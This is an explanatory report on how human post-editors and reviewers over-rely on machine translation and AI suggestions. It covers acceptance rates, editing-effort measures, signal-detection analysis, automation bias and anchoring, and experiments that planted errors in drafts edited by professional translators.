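# Over-reliance on AI Suggestions in Post-Editing: Acceptance Rates, Editing Effort and When Acceptance Stops Being a Check

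## Post-editing, acceptance rates and what makes acceptance a check

Post-editing is correcting a machine-made draft, most often a machine translation, until it is fit for use. O'Brien (2022), in *How to deal with errors in machine translation*, traces the name to the early days of the technology, when people sent a text to the translation system, waited for it to come back and then edited it, after ("post") the automatic stage. People now do much the same with drafts from large language models and, in a looser sense, with any tool that proposes changes to a text and lets a person decide on them.

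Post-editors review machine output because it contains mistakes. Over-reliance means accepting output that they should have rejected or changed. It is hard to spot from outside because approving a wrong sentence looks the same as approving a right one. The easiest figure to obtain is the acceptance rate, the share of suggestions (drafts or proposed changes) that the editor keeps or inserts. On its own, this rate cannot distinguish over-reliance from good machine output. Most of the direct evidence comes from professional translators. There are few studies of copy-editors, and findings about one group may not apply to the other.

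### A missing "no"

Sarti, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *QE4PE*, gave professional translators a medical text with the English sentence "No significant differences were found with respect to principal diagnoses". The Dutch draft beside it read "Er werden significante verschillen gevonden met betrekking tot de belangrijkste diagnoses", which means that significant differences *were* found. The researchers had removed the word *geen* ("no") to create a planted error, a mistake inserted to test whether reviewers find it. The Dutch sentence is still fluent and grammatical, so someone who reads only the Dutch sees no sign of the error. Of the six professionals who saw this error in Dutch or Italian without any highlighting on the text, three corrected it.

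Post-editing involves three texts, according to ISO 18587, the post-editing standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2017): the source, the machine output and the final version. An editor can catch the missing *geen* only by comparing the machine output with the source. In *Differentiating editing, post-editing, and revision*, do Carmo and Moorkens distinguish checking from editing. Checking is reading a segment, usually a sentence, to decide whether it can stand. Editing is the deleting, inserting, moving and replacing that follows if it cannot. In the Dutch example, the editing is one insertion that takes a second to type. All the difficulty is in the checking, which leaves no trace in the text when the editor decides to change nothing.

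Translation scholars disagree about how finished a machine-translated draft is. In the Knowledge Centre on Translation and Interpretation's *Revision and post-editing*, the European Commission reserves "revision" for human translations and "post-editing" for machine ones, but O'Brien regards post-editing as fundamentally a revision task. Do Carmo and Moorkens think this is a mistake. They argue that a reviser mostly reads, hoping to validate a good translator's work, whereas a machine translation is only a set of hypotheses and the post-editor alone is responsible for the result. They grant that the other side has a strong argument, since several studies found that post-editors spend most of their time pausing rather than typing. For over-reliance, the label probably matters less than how finished the editor expects the draft to be. An editor who takes it for finished work will tend to stop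 only where the text reads badly, and so pass over errors in fluent Dutch.

### Whole drafts and single changes

When a translator edits a whole machine-translated draft, doing nothing counts as acceptance, because the machine's sentence stays unless somebody changes it. With a single proposed change, such as a correction from a grammar checker or a tracked change in a manuscript, the existing text stays unless somebody accepts the change. An inattentive person therefore ends up with the machine's version in the first case and the author's in the second, at least where the software has no button for accepting everything at once. O'Brien describes interactive machine translation, which is somewhere between the two. The translator confirms the output word by word and the system adjusts the rest of the sentence in real time, much like predictive text on a phone.

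This affects what an acceptance rate measures. Software that requires a click on every change records one decision per suggestion, although a click doesn't prove that anyone read the suggestion. A whole draft isn't divided into suggestions, so the rate depends on what is counted. The editor who restores *geen* has not accepted the draft if we count sentences, but has accepted all eleven of the machine's words if we count the words that survive. Comparing rates for individual suggestions with rates for whole drafts therefore requires considerable care.

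Whole-draft editing also lets an editor fix part of a sentence and leave a more serious error in it. An editor might replace *belangrijkste* with a better translation of "principal", feel that the sentence is done, and leave its meaning reversed. When measuring over-reliance, it makes sense to score by the error and count it as accepted if it remains after editing, whatever else the editor changed.

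### How much correction the job calls for

Whether a suggestion is wrong depends partly on the brief. ISO defines full post-editing as editing to produce a text comparable to a human translation, and light post-editing as editing to produce one that is "merely comprehensible". O'Brien doubts that the two can be clearly separated. One of her examples is a machine-translated sentence in which pre-school teachers "could be training" to bring in foreign languages "in early learn settings". Changing "training" to "trained" and "learn" to "learning" takes a moment, so judged by speed this is light editing. But the guidelines for light editing would probably require neither change, and those for full editing would require both.

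The guidelines she has in mind come from the Translation Automation User Society, an industry body, which published them in 2010. For both light and full edits, they tell the editor to use as much of the raw output as possible and to make sure that no information has been lost or added, so the *geen* has to be restored under either brief. Leaving clumsy style alone is correct in a light edit, but in a full edit it may be undercorrection, which means leaving a wrong suggestion or passage as it is. Rewriting it in a light edit would be overcorrection, which means changing something that was already right for its purpose. The same diligence therefore produces a higher acceptance rate under a light brief.

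The levels will probably survive the next edition of the standard. The draft published in September 2026 by DIN (2026), the German standards body, has "non-human translation output" in its title and adds annex material on generative AI and large language models, but it keeps types and levels of post-editing. In *ISO 18587*, an account of the revision from a British translation companies' association, Crossley explains that the customer's specifications will guide the choice of level. What counts as a wrong suggestion therefore depends partly on the contract, so readers need the brief to interpret a study's acceptance rate.

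### Editing effort, and why little of it is ambiguous

Researchers who cannot easily tell right suggestions from wrong ones often measure editing effort instead, meaning the time, keystrokes and attention a person spends correcting a draft. This three-part division goes back to Hans-Peter Krings, whose study appeared in English in 2001. Krings had people post-edit on paper in front of a camera, with machine translations much worse than today's, and his division has outlasted his findings. *Identifying the Machine Translation Error Types with the Greatest Impact* (Daems, Vandepitte and colleagues, 2017) sets it out as follows.

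- **Temporal effort** is how long the editor takes to turn the machine output into a high-quality translation.
- **Technical effort** is the physical work of deleting, inserting and reordering.
- **Cognitive effort** is the mental work: reading, comparing with the source, deciding.

Temporal effort depends on both technical and cognitive effort. A stopwatch or keystroke log can measure temporal and technical effort, but researchers have to infer cognitive effort from pauses between keystrokes, from eye trackers that record where and how long the gaze rests, or from asking people to think aloud, which slows down the work being timed. *QE4PE* uses only the keystroke log and discards any pause longer than five minutes as a probable break. *Time Is Effort* (2025) extends the same three kinds of effort from translation to grammar-correction tools, which are closer to copy-editing.

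According to *Estimating post-editing effort* (2019), the most widely used indirect measure of how much work a draft needs is HTER, the human-targeted translation edit rate. Snover, Dorr and colleagues introduced it in *A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (2006) as a measure of machine translation quality. HTER is the smallest number of edits that turns the machine's output into the corrected version, divided by the number of words, so three edits in 20 words give 0.15. An edit is the insertion, deletion or substitution of one word, or the shift of a run of words to another place. A shift counts as one edit regardless of the length of the run or the distance it moves. Snover and colleagues took the word count from existing reference translations instead of the corrected text so that annotators could not improve the score by writing long sentences.

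HTER compares the machine output with the final text, and Daems and colleagues object that it misses everything the editor does in between. An editor may rewrite a phrase four times and settle on something close to the original. The number of edits also doesn't always reflect how much thought they took. In the Dutch sentence, restoring *geen* is one edit in twelve words, an HTER of about 0.08, though the editor may have had to read both languages carefully to find the gap.

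A more serious problem for measuring over-reliance is that neither HTER nor a keystroke count distinguishes a good draft from one whose errors the editor missed. An editor who misses an error and changes nothing scores 0, and so does one who carefully reads a perfect draft and rightly leaves it alone. Time helps a little, since an editor who spent half a second on a sentence probably didn't read it, but a long pause may come from doubt about something other than the error.

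Snover and colleagues found this problem in their own data. Four native speakers of English corrected machine translations of 100 Arabic sentences, using reference translations because they were not required to know Arabic. Other annotators then checked the corrected texts without seeing the machine output and changed an average of 0.63 words per sentence, which raised the average HTER. The first annotators had "erred in favor of the system output" and overlooked small errors, such as those in verb agreement and tense. This was partly because the researchers had coached them to make few edits, but working post-editors get much the same instruction when a guideline tells them to keep as much of the raw output as possible. Missed errors make the machine look better on a measure that takes the human's corrections as the standard, whether they result from instructions, automation bias (giving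 automated advice more weight than the evidence warrants) or complacency (checking a system less than its error rate calls for).

### Right and wrong suggestions, accepted and rejected

To tell whether acceptance works as a check, evaluators need to establish independently which suggestions were wrong, then count decisions on correct and wrong suggestions separately. This gives four categories, since each suggestion is either correct or wrong and is either accepted or not.

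| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer rejects or corrects |
|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion is right** | Good text stands | Needless rejection (under-reliance) |
| **Suggestion is wrong** | Error gets through (over-reliance) | Error caught |

An acceptance rate adds up the left-hand column and ignores the rows. Written out, it is

acceptance rate = (1 − e) × A_right + e × A_wrong

where e is the share of suggestions that are wrong, A_right the share of right suggestions that the reviewer accepts, and A_wrong the share of wrong suggestions that the reviewer accepts.

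In a hypothetical set of 1,000 suggestions, 100 are wrong, so e is 0.1. Reviewer X accepts 95% of the right suggestions and 45% of the wrong ones. Reviewer Y accepts 90% of each.

| Decisions on 1,000 suggestions | Reviewer X | Reviewer Y |
|---|---|---|
| Right, accepted | 855 | 810 |
| Right, rejected | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong, accepted | 45 | 90 |
| Wrong, rejected | 55 | 10 |
| Acceptance rate | 90% | 90% |

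Both reviewers accept 900 suggestions, but X lets 45 errors through and Y lets 90 through. One suggestion in ten was wrong before review. Among accepted suggestions, the share of errors falls to 5% for X but stays at 10% for Y, who could have done as well by rejecting one suggestion in ten at random. The reviewers differ in discrimination, the acceptance rate for right suggestions minus the rate for wrong ones, which is 50 percentage points for X and zero for Y.

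Suppose the machine improves until only 1% of its suggestions are wrong, and X reviews them exactly as before. X's acceptance rate becomes 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.45, or 94.5%. That is four and a half points higher, although X is just as careful. If X instead stops noticing errors altogether and accepts wrong suggestions as often as right ones, the rate is 95%, only half a point higher, which no manager watching a dashboard would notice. As the machine improves, the acceptance rate depends less on what the reviewer does with its mistakes.

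Logs of accepted and rejected suggestions alone cannot separate the formula's three unknowns, because an acceptance rate fixes only their combination. Useful studies therefore take more work. Researchers can plant errors to measure A_wrong for errors of that kind, or have independent experts grade every suggestion to measure all three unknowns.

### Seeing errors and being willing to reject

Researchers outside editing have measured how often people accept AI advice when it is right and when it is wrong. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) had 240 people judge the prices of used cars with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. People who saw only the overall advice accepted 67.8% of it when it was right and 56.2% when it was wrong. A different group also saw the AI's separate assessments of the photographs and the specifications, each with a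 written explanation, and accepted 77.4% of the right advice and 64.6% of the wrong. The overall acceptance rate was about 74% in this group, compared with 65% in the first, but discrimination, the gap between the rates for right and wrong advice, was only slightly higher, at 12.8 points compared with 11.6.

The second group nevertheless made more correct decisions, 66.9% against 61.8%. The AI was right more often than the people were, so anything that made them agree with it more would have raised their score, and accepting everything would have scored 75%. Mishra and colleagues, following earlier work, call this a blind-adherence paradox. Across the four versions of the display that they compared, the fall in caught errors was not statistically reliable, though the rise in accepted correct advice was. The task involved car prices rather than prose, and the participants were not editors,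 but the same arithmetic would apply to a translation agency that judged its reviewers by the accuracy of the final text. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, makes the general point that people who follow an accurate system may perform well while merely complying with it.

Two different things can lie behind a high A_wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) treats the overseer of an AI as a detector who must accept or reject, and borrows two quantities from signal detection theory, a branch of psychology that deals with telling signals from noise. Sensitivity, written d′, is how far apart flawed and sound work look to the reviewer. The criterion, c, is how much evidence of a problem the reviewer wants before rejecting. In numbers,

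d′ = z(share of wrong suggestions rejected) − z(share of right suggestions rejected)

where z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve. X rejects 55% of the wrong suggestions and 5% of the right ones, which gives 0.13 + 1.64, or about 1.77. Y rejects 10% of each and gets zero. By the same sum, the people judging cars went from about 0.31 to 0.38. They saw the AI's errors hardly any better; they had mostly become less willing to overrule it.

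Willingness to reject suggestions matters a great deal, even for someone who is good at spotting errors. Suppose X keeps a d′ of 1.77 but grows reluctant to object, perhaps because of complaints about needless changes, and now rejects only 1% of right suggestions instead of 5%. The share of wrong suggestions that X catches then drops from 55% to about 29%. X's ability hasn't changed, so training in how to spot errors would be a poor remedy. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that the usual figures, accuracy and agreement with the AI, can hide such shifts in the threshold.

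These measures don't carry over neatly to editing. Much of the research on AI advice descends from studies of human advisers, where the standard measure was acceptance of advice, as *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recounts. Newer designs often ask people for their own answer before showing them the AI's. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) then counts acceptance only where the two answers disagreed, separately for right and wrong advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) also starts from such disagreements and divides the acceptance rate for right advice by the rate for wrong advice, so a result above 1 means more good reliance than bad. The same division applied to X's and Y's overall rates gives 2.1 and 1. But a post-editor gives no first answer, because the machine's sentence is on the screen from the start. The right suggestions an editor accepts include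 many that the editor would have written anyway, which pushes the acceptance rate above what an advice experiment would show for the same person. Acceptance rates therefore can't be compared between the two settings, but rates for right and wrong suggestions can still be compared within editing, provided that both come from the same reviewer under the same brief.

Acceptance is a check only to the extent that the reviewer accepts wrong suggestions less often than right ones. X and Y both accept 90% of suggestions, but by this definition X's approval is a partial check, while Y's is not a check.

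## Why people accept machine suggestions that are wrong

Psychologists, ergonomists and survey statisticians have tried to explain why people approve work that contains errors. Hardly any of their explanations come from research on editing. The explanations overlap, but they differ on where in a text an editor is likely to miss errors and on what would help.

### Automation bias and complacency

The idea of automation bias comes from research on aviation. In a discussion of hiring software, *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes Mosier and colleagues, who describe people using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". This leads to two kinds of error. A commission error is following machine advice that is wrong, as when an editor accepts a grammar checker's change that reverses the meaning of a sentence. An omission error is missing a problem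 because the machine didn't flag it, as when an editor looks only at the underlined phrases and passes over a wrong date.

*Black Box Warning* quotes Skitka and colleagues' argument that automated cues make people less likely to look for other information. For a post-editor, that other information is mainly the source text. If they are right, editors will consult the source less once they have a machine draft, and highlighting suspect words will draw attention away from the rest. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (Ziadeh and Knoche, 2025) describes the second effect in tasks with text and images, where tired people look only at what the AI has highlighted.

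Goddard and colleagues reviewed the medical evidence in 2012 and proposed counting "negative consultations", in which someone gives up a right answer for the machine's wrong one. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) report in *Stuck on Suggestions* that the rate ran from 6% to 11% across medical specialties, and they found about 7% in their own experiment. Their 28 pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate beside each image. The 7% is a share of all the AI-assisted estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it is not the chance that an expert accepts a wrong suggestion. Some estimates may also have changed between the two sittings for reasons unrelated to the AI. Negative consultations can be counted only when people give an answer before seeing the machine's, which post-editors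 don't normally do.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) describes complacency as a problem of attention that arises when manual tasks compete with the automated one. An editor's manual tasks include fixing clumsy phrases, looking up terms and repairing the formatting. On this view, editors would be expected to miss errors of meaning in sentences that need a lot of other repair, and to miss more of them when the deadline is close.

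Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a light workload can also be a danger, because it shrinks a person's attentional capacity. If so, the risky passages are the long clean stretches where the editor has nothing to do. The same editor could be overloaded on some days and bored on others. The remedies for the two conflict, because removing tasks helps an overloaded editor but makes things worse for a bored one.

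### Anchoring on the draft

Anchoring doesn't require trust in machines. Tversky and Kahneman showed in 1974 that even an irrelevant starting figure pulls people's later estimates towards it. If a draft works the same way, the editor starts from the machine's wording and changes too little, so the final text would stay close to the draft even where the editor changed it. A colleague's draft would have much the same effect. Working out a translation before looking at the machine's should help.

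With numbers, researchers can measure the pull as the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 20%, sees advice of 40% and settles on 30% has moved halfway toward the advice, which gives it a weight of 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues report that people move about 30% of the way on average, though general practitioners who assessed cancer risk with an AI moved about 54%. In their own study, pathologists gave the AI's estimate almost as much weight as their earlier one, and time pressure increased the AI's influence.

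This weight may not have been too high. Rosbach and colleagues note that moving halfway towards independent, well-meant advice is generally rational. Their AI was very accurate on roughly half of the images and had substantial errors on the rest, so pathologists needed to give its advice a high weight in some cases and a low one in others. An average weight doesn't show whether any of them did. The measure also fits text badly, because some wording choices, such as whether to include a "no", are all or nothing.

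*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment that helps separate anchoring from automation bias. Teachers reviewed identical student work with a deliberately wrong score, labelled as coming from either an AI or a person. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* says that more than 1,300 teachers in Greece took part. If only anchoring were at work, the label should make no difference. The Educator's *AI-generated grades less likely to be challenged by teachers* reports that when the score was too harsh, the unfairness remaining after the teachers' revision was 22% larger under the AI label. There was no significant difference when the score was too lenient.

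By that figure, about four-fifths of the gap found when harsh scores carried the AI label would also have appeared under a colleague's name. Anchoring could explain that share, but so could deference to a colleague or honest disagreement about the mark. If editors are like these teachers, giving them a draft at all may matter more than telling them a machine wrote it.

### Checking work that one can already see

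Survey organisations have had a similar problem with their quality checks. They convert people's answers, such as job descriptions, into standard codes, and a second coder often checks the first one's work. *Cognitive aspects of dependent verification in survey operations* (Lyberg, Eckman and colleagues, 2012) calls this dependent verification, because the verifier can see the result under review, and includes translation among its uses. In the paper's experiments, the second coders missed at least half of the errors. People checking a list of the homes in an area did better, adding 81% of the missing homes. This is probably because a checker can see a house whatever the list says, whereas a wrong code looks acceptable until someone works out the right one. Post-editors may likewise notice a skipped paragraph more easily than a subtle mistranslation.

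Lyberg and colleagues attribute the missed errors to four principles. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) restates them for AI suggestions. Applied to an editor, they are roughly as follows.

- **People save mental effort.** An editor will accept more if rejecting a suggestion means retyping the sentence or writing a comment to justify the change.
- **People use rules of thumb.** After a good first page, an editor may take the rest on trust.
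- **Liking for a source, or trust in it, can override reasoning.** An editor who is enthusiastic about AI will check it less.
- **People expect logic where there is only chance.** Faced with an odd term, an editor may suppose that the client's glossary requires it.

Beck and colleagues tested hypotheses from the first three explanations in a trial with 2,784 people. They drew none from the fourth because they could not observe whether someone assumes the system has a logic. That makes it the weakest of the four, even if many editors would recognise it.

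The first principle is close to automation bias, but the whole framework covers drafts by people as well as machines. The framework also includes a remedy, independent verification, in which the verifier doesn't see the first result. Lyberg and colleagues say this reduces missed errors but costs more and introduces errors of its own. In translation, it would mean translating the text again from scratch and comparing the two versions, which would lose most of the savings from post-editing.

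### Fluent text and rare errors

Errors in older machine translation often came with broken grammar, which gave the editor a reason to look at the source. Spinellis, in *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, explains why this cue is disappearing from programming. A language model generates likely next tokens (words or parts of words), so its code looks plausible even when it is faulty. The same mechanism applies to prose. Someone who read only the Dutch sentence with the missing *geen* would have a sensitivity (d′) of about zero to that error, and could accept the sentence even while thoroughly distrusting the machine.

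Fluency might also make people trust the machine more, but there is less evidence for this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes stronger automation bias from fluent, assured language as a plausible concern, but reports that none of the studies it identified tested this directly.

Maxim Topaz, who leads a team developing healthcare AI at Columbia University, used an AI tool to polish a paper, a task close to copy-editing, and the tool inserted a reference to a source that doesn't exist. Fortune (2026) reports that Topaz learned of it a few weeks after submission, when the journal asked about the reference. An invented reference has authors, a title and a year like any other, and someone who wants help with grammar and formatting has little reason to reread the bibliography. Topaz knew that language models make up sources but still missed the error.

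Errors may also become easier to miss as they become rarer. The evidence for this prevalence effect comes from another task, visual search. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to find target objects in cluttered images. The searchers missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. People who seldom find anything stop looking sooner. Editors read for meaning and don't know in advance what an error will look like, so those percentages don't apply to post-editing.

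If the prevalence effect does work in the same direction in post-editing, reviewer X would accept a larger share of wrong suggestions as the machine improved, not the constant 45% used in the earlier calculation. Fewer errors would still get through. At an error rate of 1%, only ten suggestions in 1,000 are wrong, so even if X accepted them all, the total would be lower than the previous 45. Whether the client is better off depends on which errors remain, since ten reversed meanings may do more harm than 45 wrong prepositions.

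### When checking pays

Much of this behaviour may not deserve the name of complacency. Alberdi et al (2009) argue that it may often result from complex decision making under uncertainty, in which people's use of a computer's help varies with the case, their own skill and the design of the tool. Even a very simple model of such a decision shows how a careful person could have good reason not to check. Checking a sentence pays if

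p × d × L > c

where p is the chance that the sentence contains an error, d the chance that the check finds it, L the loss that finding it avoids, and c the cost of looking. Say that looking takes 1 minute, that it finds 60% of errors, and that a missed error costs 30 minutes of complaints and corrections. Checking then pays only when p is above 1 / (0.6 × 30), or about 5.6%. If one sentence in ten is wrong, a check saves 1.8 minutes on average and costs one. If one in a hundred is wrong, it saves 11 seconds and still costs a minute.

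Better suggestions give editors less reason to check, so editors may check less even without any bias. The point at which checking stops being worthwhile also depends on the stakes and on the editor's chance of finding an error, which may be lower when the text is fluent or errors are rare.

| Loss avoided (L) | Checking pays above this error rate if d = 0.6 | The same if d = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 33% | 67% |
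| 30 minutes | 5.6% | 11% |
| 300 minutes | 0.56% | 1.1% |

The client often loses more from an error than the editor does, because few errors come back to the person who let them through. Suppose the client loses 300 minutes to an error and the editor loses five. If 2% of sentences are wrong and a check catches an error with probability d = 0.6, each check saves the client 3.6 minutes on average and the editor less than four seconds. The client would want every sentence checked, while an editor who thought only of their own time would check none. Liability, pride in the work and the hope of another job all raise the editor's loss from an error (L), though perhaps not enough to justify the checks the client wants.

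Skipping a check is reasonable if the expected losses from an error, including other people's losses, are smaller than the effort of checking, and if the editor has good grounds for judging how likely an error is. A rough translation of an internal memo would probably qualify if the system has a known record on such memos. If an error slips through, it still counts against the editor in a study that scores by errors, even though the decision not to check was sound. Editors are to blame for over-reliance when they ignore losses that fall on others or assume without evidence that an error is unlikely. A client who pays for full post-editing has already decided that checking is worth the money, and an editor who disagrees can tell the client instead of quietly skipping it.

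Using a single p for a whole document is also too crude. A mistranslated negation or dose in a medical text may cause a hundred times the loss of a clumsy phrase, and it may take no longer to check. An editor who compares those sentences with the source and skims the rest could have a high acceptance rate and still be doing the job well. But estimates of p become outdated. Editors seldom learn of the errors they miss, so one who has stopped checking will keep believing that the machine is reliable after it has got worse. Comparing a few randomly chosen sentences with the source is a quick way to find out.

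### Rejecting good advice, and experts at their own work

People also reject machine advice that is right, a tendency called algorithm aversion. Beck and colleagues cite 2015 work by Dietvorst and others, which found that people turn against an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even when it does better than humans overall. An editor who sees an absurd mistranslation on the first page may then rewrite good sentences for the rest of the chapter. Early suggestions can therefore lead an editor to rely on the machine too much if they are good, or too little if they are bad. Automation bias alone is not enough reason to assume that a given editor accepts too much.

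Another objection is that many of the experiments tested people on tasks outside their own work. Ziadeh and Knoche compared studies of AI systems that explain their recommendations and found nine with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the studies with such evidence used crowd workers, who do small online tasks for pay. They judged matters in which they had no stake or knowledge, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two studies used people with relevant training on tasks unlike their own work. Another three gave experts a realistic version of their own task and found much weaker evidence. (These counts add up to ten, not nine.) All four studies without automation bias also had experts doing work that fitted their jobs.

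Ziadeh and Knoche suspect that much of the reported bias comes from participants who had no incentive to review the recommendations carefully. That fits the cost model, since L is close to zero for a crowd worker who just wants to finish. But the comparison covers few studies, and most of those that found bias also asked for predictions, which are harder to check than a translation. Expertise, motivation and difficulty varied together, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

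Expertise alone offers little protection against wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. The least experienced readers rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly. The gaps between right and wrong suggestions include whatever help the right ones gave, so they overstate the harm from the wrong ones, but the readers were specialists who read mammograms for a living. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of electrocardiograms in which clinicians accepted a wrong automated diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of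 cases.

The pathologists in Rosbach and colleagues' study tended to rely less on the AI when they had more experience or were more confident in their unaided estimates. They tended to rely on it more when they were confident in the estimates they made with its help, so an editor who feels sure of a text after reading the machine's version may just have been persuaded by it. Like the experts in these studies, professional translators are skilled and work in their own field. But those paid a fixed rate per word also have the same reason to hurry as crowd workers, so the survey's reassuring result may apply less to them.

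## Experiments that plant errors in translations edited by professionals

Two recent experiments gave professional translators the kind of work they normally do, using drafts with known errors, to measure directly how often they leave errors uncorrected. Both also tested software meant to help. Quality estimation predicts where a machine translation is wrong without seeing a correct version, and the editing program highlights the suspect words. Automatic post-editing proposes corrections. Either could make errors easier to find, but could also lead editors to skip whatever it leaves unmarked.

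### Thirteen errors in Italian and Dutch

Sarti and colleagues, who removed *geen* from the sentence about principal diagnoses, ran the larger experiment. They recruited 42 professionals, half working from English into Italian and half from English into Dutch. In each language, three people edited the drafts in advance to show which words professionals would change, 12 took part in the main task, and six graded the results. The 24 people in the main task each edited about 6,800 words of biomedical abstracts and social media posts translated by NLLB, an openly available model. The researchers planted the same 13 critical errors in the drafts for both languages. Some reversed a statement's meaning, while others swapped two numbers, garbled an acronym or translated a name literally.

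Everyone in the main task edited the same texts, but each of the four groups of six editors saw different highlights. Each group had a faster, an average and a slower editor in each language, based on their speed in a warm-up task. The researchers didn't tell anyone which kind of highlight they were seeing.

| Group | What the highlights marked | Planted errors highlighted | Planted errors edited |
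|---|---|---|---|
| No highlights | Nothing | None | 44% |
| Oracle | Words that at least two of the three earlier translators had changed | 65% | 63% |
| Supervised | Words that xCOMET, a model trained on errors marked by people, predicted to be wrong | 62% | 60% |
| Unsupervised | Words whose probability varied most when the researchers ran the translation model ten times with random parts switched off | 100% | 60% |

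Translators without highlights left 56% of the planted errors in place. This share is A_wrong in the acceptance formula for errors of this kind. Translators with highlights left 37% to 40%. Sarti and colleagues describe the gain as 16 to 20% more errors edited, meaning percentage points. Each percentage is based on 78 chances to catch an error (six people with 13 errors each). The group without highlights edited 34 errors, and the groups with highlights each edited 13 to 15 more.

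Four of the 13 planted errors were wrong acronyms, three of them in the same document, and these four account for roughly half to two-thirds of the improvement from highlighting. Translators without highlights edited 4% of the acronym errors and 61% of the others. With highlights, those figures rose to between 29% and 46% for acronyms and between 70% and 74% for the rest. A wrong acronym, like the wrong survey codes that second coders let through, looks acceptable until someone compares it with the source.

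Highlighting did not help translators fix the missing "no". Ten of the 24 fixed it: three of the six without highlights, three of the six with supervised highlights, and two of the six in each of the other two groups. The supervised and unsupervised highlights had both flagged the spot in both languages. One possible reason is that a missing word can't be highlighted. The highlight has to fall on the neighbouring words, which are correct, and an editor who finds nothing wrong with them may move on.

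Oracle highlights mark only words that at least two of three professionals had changed when they edited the draft beforehand, using their usual software and without any logging. About a third of the planted errors had no oracle highlight because fewer than two of the three had changed those words. Missed errors therefore weren't caused only by the unfamiliar editing program in the main task, which lacked glossaries and a spellchecker.

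The unsupervised highlights' perfect score probably overstates how well they detect errors. They measure the translation model's uncertainty about each word, and the model had not produced the planted words. The model's own errors are words to which it assigned a high enough probability to output, so they should be harder to detect this way.

### Edits that the highlights provoked

The groups also differed in how much they edited. In Italian, translators without highlights changed 5% of the characters in the draft, while those with highlights changed 12% to 16%. In Dutch, translators without highlights edited more, changing 14% of the characters compared with 9% to 11% for those with highlights.

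More editing doesn't necessarily mean that people found more errors. A translator may change a phrase only because it is highlighted, and the highlights will then look accurate when checked against the edits. Sarti and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by projecting highlights onto the work of people who never saw them. The example below uses the supervised highlights in Italian.

1. Take the translators who saw the highlights and count the share of highlighted characters that they changed. It was 28%.
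2. Lay the same highlights over the same sentences as edited by the translators who saw plain text. They had changed 14% of those characters.
3. Repeat the second step with highlights placed at random. The plain-text translators had changed 6% of those.

People who couldn't see xCOMET's highlights still changed the places it had marked more than twice as often as random ones (14% versus 6%), which is evidence that xCOMET finds real trouble spots. With the highlights visible, the rate was 28%, so by this estimate the highlights prompted about half of the editing in highlighted text.

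The published ratios also make it possible to work out what happened in the rest of the text.

| Translators | Highlighted characters changed | Other characters changed |
|---|---|---|
| Italian, saw supervised highlights | 28% | 14% |
| Italian, saw plain text | 14% | 4% |
| Dutch, saw supervised highlights | 24% | 7% |
| Dutch, saw plain text | 28% | 12% |

The Italian translators with highlights also changed far more of the unhighlighted text, and the colour can't have prompted those edits directly. Perhaps the highlights made them suspicious of the whole draft. But the three people in that group may also just edit heavily, in which case the method overestimates the highlights' effect.

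In Dutch, translators with highlights changed less of the unmarked text than those without, but this difference depends a great deal on one translator who edited heavily. It would be worrying if it held up, because it is what one would expect if highlighting draws attention away from everything else. In Sarti and colleagues' breakdown by editing speed, the average-speed Dutch translator without highlights changed 19% of the biomedical text and 32% of the social media text, while the fastest changed 2% and 7%. Leaving out the average-speed translator lowers the overall Dutch rate without highlights to about 9%, much the same as the rate with them.

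Sarti and colleagues suggest that cultural factors may explain the difference between the two languages, and report that the pattern was consistent across their participants. With three people per group in each language, individual habits seem a more likely explanation. Their analysis of editing times shows how much individuals matter. A statistical model explained 93% of the variation when it included the identity of the translator and the sentence, and 41% when it did not.

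The projection method separates edits that would have happened anyway from edits provoked by highlights. Provoked edits can include fixes to planted errors that the editor would otherwise have missed, so independent grading is needed to tell whether the extra edits were worth making. In the sample that the graders checked, the raw Italian drafts contained 55 major errors. On average, 19 remained after editing without highlights, 28 with supervised highlights, 42 with unsupervised highlights and 6 with oracle highlights. The Italian groups with software highlights changed around three times as much text as the group without highlights, but ended up with more major errors.

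The Dutch results don't follow this pattern. Of 39 major errors in the raw drafts, 24 remained after editing without highlights, 30 with supervised highlights, 18 with unsupervised highlights and 32 with oracle highlights. If highlights reduce serious errors in general, the effect is too small to detect given the differences between people. The planted errors are clearer evidence because they were the same for everyone and indisputably wrong.

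### A second experiment, with suggested corrections

Highlights show editors where to look but not what to write, so in *Smarter edits?*, Van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026) also tested suggested corrections. Eight experienced freelancers each edited eight draft Dutch translations of English texts, four news and four biomedical, of about 200 words each. Every draft contained two planted errors, such as a reversed negation, a serious mistranslation or an omission.

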